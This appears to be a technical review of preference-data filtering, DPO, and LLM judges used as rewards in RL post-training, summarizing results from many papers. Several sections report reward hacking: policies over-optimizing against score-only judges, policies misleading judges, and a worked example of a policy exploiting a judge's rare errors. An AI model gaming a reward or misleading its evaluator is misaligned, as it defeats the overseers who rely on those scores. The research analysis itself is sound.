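Training on the easier half of UltraFeedback raised the length-corrected win rate from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral 7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama 3 8B. The main comparison has no random half, but the smaller dataset alone probably doesn't explain the gain, since Deng and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B did much worse when trained on random subsets of UltraFeedback than on the full dataset. The gain came from leaving out the hard pairs, and showing the easy pairs in order of difficulty made little difference.

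To check whether the hard pairs were mislabelled, Gao and colleagues flipped the labels on the hardest 40% of a smaller dataset. Performance still dropped, and they concluded that label errors were not the main cause. The experiment makes it unlikely that most of the hard pairs were mislabelled, but a large minority could have been. If 40% of those labels were wrong, for example, flipping them all would leave 60% wrong.

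They also flipped UltraFeedback labels that conflicted with a reward model's scores. The length-corrected win rate rose by 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama. Yeh and Li measured a small loss when GPT-4o flipped labels in the same dataset, so flipping appears to have almost no effect on UltraFeedback.

Other researchers have had success with hard pairs. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects pairs whose two responses receive similar implicit rewards from a model trained with DPO. Policies trained on these smaller datasets beat those trained on the full dataset in 88% of comparisons. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) divides UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the two responses' scores. Ordinary DPO worked best on the group with the largest gaps, but the researchers argue that close pairs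 are still informative if the training method handles them differently. They also cite earlier work in which filtering out difficult pairs made models less truthful.

The disagreement may come partly from different meanings of "hard". In Gao and colleagues' ranking, the pairs with the highest losses are those where the model scores the rejected response far above the preferred one, and wrong labels are likely to be more common among them. When the model scores the two responses almost equally, the label may well be right. A developer could therefore remove the pairs where the model strongly contradicts the label and still keep the close ones.

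On all three of Deng and colleagues' datasets, training on pairs with a near-zero gap in score between the chosen and rejected responses worked worse than training on random pairs, whether the reward model or the small DPO model measured the gap. They also selected pairs whose two responses were similar by a measure based on word probabilities. For Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback, these pairs gave a length-corrected win rate of 28.2%, compared with 22.7% for random pairs. The base version gained only 1.6 points, so a model that already follows instructions may benefit more from such pairs.

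### How much data to discard

Yeh and Li recommend removing 20% to 30% of pairs, roughly the share of wrong labels that earlier researchers estimated for Anthropic-HH. But in their own results, no removal share consistently gave the highest reward. One of the two filters they varied ranks pairs by the reward gap, measured with models trained on the same dataset.

| Share removed | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
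|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| 10% | 6.143 | 3.992 | 5.998 | 5.657 |
| 20% | 5.931 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| 30% | 6.333 | 3.842 | 5.884 | 6.401 |
| 40% | 6.057 | 3.731 | 5.870 | 6.544 |

On UltraFeedback, each further increase in the removal rate lowered the reward. The other datasets show no clear trend. In the main comparison of 13 methods, Yeh and Li report this filter's best result from four removal rates but had only one result for GPT-4o's filter, which favors this filter.

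The best share of preference pairs to train on seems to depend on the size of the policy. Gao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on a dataset of about 7,000 pairs, adding pairs from easy to hard. The 3-billion-parameter model did best with the easiest 64% of the data, and the 14-billion-parameter model with the easiest 81%. These figures are approximate because they come from curves fitted to ten runs per model. If the trend continues, a filter tuned on a small model would discard too much data for a large one.

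The best amount of filtering also depends on how noisy the labels are. In one of Cai and Li's simulations, users chose at random about a quarter of the time, which makes about 12.5% of the labels wrong, and keeping 80% of the users worked best. When users chose at random half the time, a stricter filter worked better. Removing too many users hurt the results in every case.

Deng and colleagues found that DPO's β setting matters too. With β at 0.01 instead of 0.1, the policy keeps learning from pairs it already separates well. At that setting, 3,000 well-chosen pairs of responses sampled from Llama 3 8B Instruct worked about as well as the full dataset, which was 20 times as large.

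Reward models can tolerate a lot of random noise in their training labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half of the labels with arbitrary ones lowered a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 75.7%. When errors are random like this, filtering helps less, and a filter that discards many correct labels may do more harm than the errors.

A developer who knows which annotator gave each label can also keep every pair and give less weight to labels from unreliable annotators. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates each annotator's reliability during training. On MultiPref, which has labels from 227 people, this raised the length-corrected win rate over ordinary DPO from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama 3 8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral 7B.

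## Reinforcement learning runs that use judge scores as the reward

A filter uses the judge's scores once, before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the judge scores each new batch of responses, and training updates the policy to raise those scores. Rare errors that would do little harm in a filter can then matter a great deal, so a judge that agrees more closely with human rankings doesn't necessarily train a better policy.

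### Similar agreement, opposite results

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, instead of people, as the reference evaluator to score responses from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller judges, built on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 examples to predict those scores.

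Some judges learned to output only a score. Others learned to reason first, by imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning along with its scores. The reasoning judges then went through GRPO with the reward

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

where s is the reference's score, ŝ is the judge's, and 81 is the largest possible squared error. An exact match earns 1, and a score three points off earns 0.89. This stage mainly fixed the format, cutting malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%.

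The researchers then used each judge to train policies, starting from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. They sampled eight responses per prompt and used the judge's expected score as the reward. After training, gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

Before fine-tuning, Qwen3 models mostly agreed better with the reference when they reasoned. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated this difference. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between some of the judges and the reference on 738 examples, along with the reference's ratings of the resulting policies.

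| Judge | Agreement with the reference | Reference's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 0.878 | Low by the end |
| 14B, score only, with a rubric for each prompt | 0.897 | Low by the end |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation and GRPO | 0.893 | High by the end |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation and GRPO | 0.859 | High by the end |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 0.860 | Low by the end |

With score-only judges, most policies eventually reached the maximum reward of 9, while the reference's scores for them rose at first and then fell. This pattern is called over-optimization, or reward hacking. Larger judges led to a higher peak and delayed the fall, but no judge size prevented it, and neither did a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

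Agreement predicted these results poorly. The judge with the highest agreement in the table produced bad policies, and two judges with almost identical agreement (0.859 and 0.860) had opposite results. The difference between those two was that only one had imitated the reference's reasoning.

That advantage may be partly due to the design, since gpt-oss-120b was used both to train the reasoning judges and to grade the policies. A judge trained to reason like gpt-oss-120b may also miss the same flaws. Liu and colleagues found that the policies trained with reasoning judges scored well partly by misleading judges, including gpt-oss-120b. So the experiment doesn't show that training with reasoning judges produces policies that people would prefer.

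When the researchers varied how much the 8B judge reasoned, agreement and results did rise together. With about 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of a word), agreement was 0.799, 0.860 and 0.893, and the reference generally rated the policies higher as the reasoning grew longer. A smaller experiment with judges that compared two responses repeated the main result. The judge that gave only its choice was 90.0% accurate and the reasoning judge 94.8%, but the reference rated only the reasoning judge's policy highly. Training with comparisons took about six times as long.

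### How training finds a judge's errors

A judge can agree well with human rankings on a fixed set of responses and still make errors that the policy later learns to exploit. Suppose a judge scores ordinary responses accurately but gives a 9 to an unusual kind of response that deserves a 2. If the policy writes that kind once in a thousand responses, a test set of 738 will contain fewer than one on average, and the judge's measured agreement will barely drop.

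If a judge overrates about one bad response in every 1,000 it scores, training on 1,000 prompts with eight responses each will produce about eight such errors. When the other seven responses to a prompt all score 6, the overrated one gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. The update makes the bad response more likely, so later batches contain more like it. The judge's agreement with human rankings on the original test set stays the same.

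Using a judge to choose among finished responses is safer than training on its scores, because the policy doesn't learn from the choice. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, judges picked the best of several responses from a frozen policy. The average gain over a single response grew from 7.8 points out of 100 with four candidates to 17.2 points with 40. A judge can therefore be reliable enough to choose among 40 responses and still fail as a training reward over hundreds of updates.

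### Constant and nearly constant scores

GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses with equal scores, because every advantage is zero. A constant judge score also has no effect when a developer adds it to another reward. Suppose the four programs in a group earn 1, 0, 1 and 0 for passing or failing a test. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are 1, −1, 1 and −1. If a judge gives each program 0.8 for readability, the rewards become 1.8, 0.8, 1.8 and 0.8. The mean rises to 1.3 but the standard deviation stays at 0.5, so the advantages don't change. The same happens when judge scores differ between prompts but not between responses to the same prompt, a problem that can be detected with the within-prompt correlation.

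Nearly constant scores, by contrast, still give the policy an update of ordinary size. Rewards of 8.98, 8.99, 8.99 and 9.00 have a standard deviation of about 0.007, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Expected scores make such small differences possible, and the policies in Liu and colleagues' experiment spent much of their training close to the maximum score. Updates based on tiny differences may have contributed to the over-optimization, but the researchers didn't test this.

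*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addressed the problem of constant rewards when training a judge. If a judge is rewarded only for naming the right winner, all the correct verdicts in a group earn the same reward, whatever their reasoning. *RIGHTDIFF* therefore also rewarded verdicts for identifying the differences that mattered according to checked reference evidence. It used training pairs that the judge had got right in two to six of eight attempts, so that a group would usually contain both right and wrong verdicts.

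A quality score that varies can still be unhelpful. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, trained one model to write a plan and had a frozen model turn the plan into code. A reward model trained on a language model's rubric scores graded the plans. The researchers compared several rewards for Qwen2.5 7B on coding benchmarks:

- With test results as the only reward, the system solved 52.28% of the problems.
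- When they added the plan's quality score, it solved 51.55%.
- When they multiplied the quality score by how much the plan improved the frozen model's success rate, it solved 54.89%.

The drop from 52.28% to 51.55% is about nine problems out of 1,228 and could be chance. But the quality score had no visible benefit until the researchers tied it to whether the plan helped.

### True/false verdicts or ratings

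*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* also compared grading formats in GRPO runs on medical and scientific questions. Each question has a rubric of weighted criteria, and the judge normally assesses one criterion per call. The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the response meets. With five equally weighted criteria, true/false verdicts allow only six possible rewards, while ratings from 0 to 10 in whole numbers allow 51.

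The researchers trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, using either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. GPT-OSS-120B scored the trained policies on four test sets. Policies trained on ratings scored higher than those trained on true/false verdicts in 10 of the 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge.

The stronger judge's ratings were nevertheless less accurate than its true/false verdicts in all four settings where the researchers measured accuracy. The accuracy figures are not quite comparable, because a true/false verdict had to match the majority of three other models, while a rating earned partial credit for being close to those models' average rating.

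According to the paper, the training results are better because ratings produce fewer ties. In a group of eight responses, six might earn 0.8, one 0.6 and one 0. The six tied responses account for 15 of the group's 28 pairs. Each of the six receives an advantage of 0.47, and the others receive −0.28 and −2.56, so the policy learns to avoid the two worst responses but not which of the other six to prefer.

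When the judge generated an explanation before its true/false verdict, 26% to 38% of pairs were tied, and all eight rewards were equal in 3% to 8% of groups. Using ratings instead of verdicts reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject.

The rating and standard true/false prompts differ in the order of the judge's output as well as in the number of possible scores. The judge gives its rating before its explanation, but explains first under the standard true/false prompt. The paper also includes true/false runs with the verdict first, which allow a fairer comparison. Ratings did better than these in seven of eight comparisons with the stronger judge but worse in all eight with the weaker one.

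These are the average test scores, from 0 to 1, over both policies and all four test sets:

| Format | Weaker judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| True/false, explanation first | 0.341 | 0.352 |
| True/false, verdict first | 0.359 | 0.353 |
| True/false, no explanation | 0.349 | 0.350 |
| Rating from 0 to 10, number first | 0.344 | 0.363 |
| True/false, all criteria in one call | 0.329 | 0.348 |

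The differences are small, and repeated runs of the same setting often varied by about 0.01. Still, the choice of format mattered about as much as the choice of judge. The weaker judge with the verdict first did slightly better on average than the stronger judge with any true/false format. GPT-OSS-120B may also favour policies trained with GPT-OSS-20B, which comes from the same family.

Ties explain only part of these results. For the weaker judge, putting the verdict first increased the share of tied pairs in all four combinations of policy and subject, yet the policies scored higher in all eight comparisons. In one medical run with the stronger judge, leaving out the explanation doubled the share of tied pairs from 35% to 69%, and the share of groups with no differences at all rose from 6% to 39%. The test scores didn't fall. (The tie rates cover only the first 80 training steps of one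 run per setting.)

Finer scores seem to help when the judge can make the finer distinctions correctly. The weaker judge's ratings also had fewer ties, but they beat the verdicts it gave after writing an explanation in only three of eight comparisons.

### Giving the verdict before the explanation

Putting the verdict before the explanation gave the best or joint-best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons of the three true/false formats, though it barely helped the stronger judge. The paper suggests that a mistaken explanation can mislead a weak judge if it comes before the verdict. This fits the earlier finding by Wang, Zhang and Choi that small judges often gave more accurate pointwise scores without an explanation.

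Misleading explanations can't account for all of the gain. Verdicts followed by an explanation led to better policies than verdicts alone in 12 of 16 comparisons, even though an explanation written after the verdict can't influence it. The prompt's request for an explanation may have changed the verdicts, and some of the difference may also be variation between training runs.

The researchers repeated the comparisons with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both policy and judge. Giving the verdict before the explanation did better than the reverse order on three of four test sets, but on the fourth it did worse by 0.035, more than its combined gain on the other three. Ratings also did better than true/false verdicts on three of the four. Assessing all the criteria in one call saved computation and did better on two of the four.

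### Which measure predicted people's votes

An older experiment did ask people to compare the trained policies. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark meant to predict how well a reward model will work in training. They had nine popular reward models score the same 128,000 responses, 16 for each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they used a model's highest-scoring response as the chosen one and a response of randomly selected rank as the rejected one. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO separately on each reward model's pairs.

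Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting policies and three unmodified models, without knowing which was which. The best policy scored 1216 and the worst 1172, compared with 1178 for the model before training. On the usual scale for such scores, the best policy would beat the original model about 55% of the time. Four of the nine policies scored no better than the original.

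The size of the reward model did not predict how well the policy scored. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy, and a 7-billion-parameter model did better than a 20-billion-parameter one from the same series.

Frick and colleagues then checked which measurements of the reward models predicted the votes. The best predictor was pairwise accuracy on a separate set of 16,038 human preferences. Spearman and Kendall correlations had almost no predictive value, but they were computed on rankings of 20 chatbots, not on rankings of responses to one prompt. DPO learns from pairs of responses, and a reward model can misjudge many pairs while still ranking the chatbots correctly overall.

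The researchers report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the results. It rose to 0.80 when they weighted the prompt categories in which a reward model did worst more heavily. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any category. With only nine policies, however, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also tried many measures, which makes it more likely that one would correlate well by chance. They trained only with DPO, in which the policy can't find new errors in the reward model during training as it can in GRPO.

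### Later tests of the same idea

Later reinforcement learning studies only partly replicated the experiment because they measured policies with benchmarks instead of votes. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used 17 reward models with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method that also trains a model to estimate future rewards. Reward models with accuracies from 49.8% to 68.5% produced similarly good policies, while less accurate ones produced worse policies.

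Accuracy predicted training results much less well when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, or when their training prompts differed. In those cases, some of the most accurate reward models failed to improve the policy. The correlation between accuracy and results was 0.87 when 113 reward models were used to pick the best of 16 responses rather than to train a policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that good accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for strong training results.

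How well a reward model's accuracy predicts the trained policy's results also depends on the accuracy test. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment (2025)* describes GRPO runs with 17 reward models. Accuracy on CARE, a test of cultural awareness, explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on M-RewardBench, a general multilingual test, explained less than 10%.

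Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, tested judges that write a rationale and name the better response. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, a model trained to judge, matched human preferences almost equally often, scoring 74.1% and 74.7% respectively on HelpSteer3, and 65.2% and 65.1% on the human preferences from Frick and colleagues' benchmark. Lai and Huang's team then trained Qwen3-8B using rewards from each judge. Both policies earned steadily higher rewards, but on outside benchmarks the one trained with Qwen3-14B improved while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

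The judges' rationales differed more than their verdicts. Gemini 3 Pro checked whether each rationale matched a reference explanation of the human preference. On HelpSteer3, 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts had a rationale that failed this check, compared with 59.0% of RRM-32B's. For example, a judge might prefer the kinder of two responses to someone upset about a failed presentation only because it has bullet points. A policy trained with that judge can get a higher reward by adding bullet points than by being kind.

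Across the judges, accuracy on the two sets of human preferences correlated only weakly with the policies' benchmark results (0.37 and 0.22). When a verdict also needed a sound rationale to count as correct, the correlations were 0.95 and 0.96. The weak result for plain accuracy depends heavily on RRM-32B. For the six other judges whose policy scores Lai and colleagues list, the correlations with plain accuracy are 0.81 and 0.65. In this small sample, accuracy was usually a useful guide, but it did not reveal that training on RRM-32B's scores would seriously harm the policy.

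Rewarding a judge only for correct verdicts can make its rationales worse. This training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of verdicts that were both correct and soundly explained fell from 44.5% to 40.1%. When Lai and colleagues gave the reward only if the rationale also passed the check, that share rose to 54.0%. A policy trained with the resulting judge averaged 61.7 on the benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for the policy trained with the verdict-only judge. The agreement filters in the earlier training recipes also check only the verdict, so they could have the same side effect.

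### How directly these results concern people

Most of these results are only indirect evidence about human rankings. A judge that matches a reference model perfectly would also reproduce that model's disagreements with people. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with gpt-oss-120b, and the grading-format study used three models to decide which verdicts were accurate. Lai and colleagues started from human preferences, but a language model wrote the reference explanations, and other models graded some of the policy benchmarks.

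Other researchers check the reward judge against people but train with only one judge, so they can't tell whether better agreement would have produced a better policy. In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction (2026)*, three legal experts rated sentencing factors that a model had extracted from 200 cases. The researchers compared three candidate judges with the experts and chose Qwen3-32B, which agreed most with the experts' ratings.

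On 100 reference examples of the task, the reward judge in *ParaAgent (2026)* agreed with human labels on 89% of quality verdicts, 83% of faithfulness verdicts and 81% of usefulness verdicts. These results are weak evidence of how well the judge grades the unusual responses that a policy may produce as it is trained to raise its reward.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL (2026)* describes a more relevant check, though it covers the judge that evaluated the policies, not the one that supplied the reward. Three researchers rated the harmfulness of 150 responses from 11 models without knowing which model or training step produced each response or how the judge had scored it. Each rater's scores were compared with the average of the other two raters' scores, and the judge's scores were compared with the same averages. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.786 for the judge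 and 0.807 for the human raters, and the rank correlation was 0.831 for the judge and 0.822 for the raters. The judge rated some kinds of response as less harmful than people did, so the researchers use its scores to track changes during training, not to measure the absolute level of harm.
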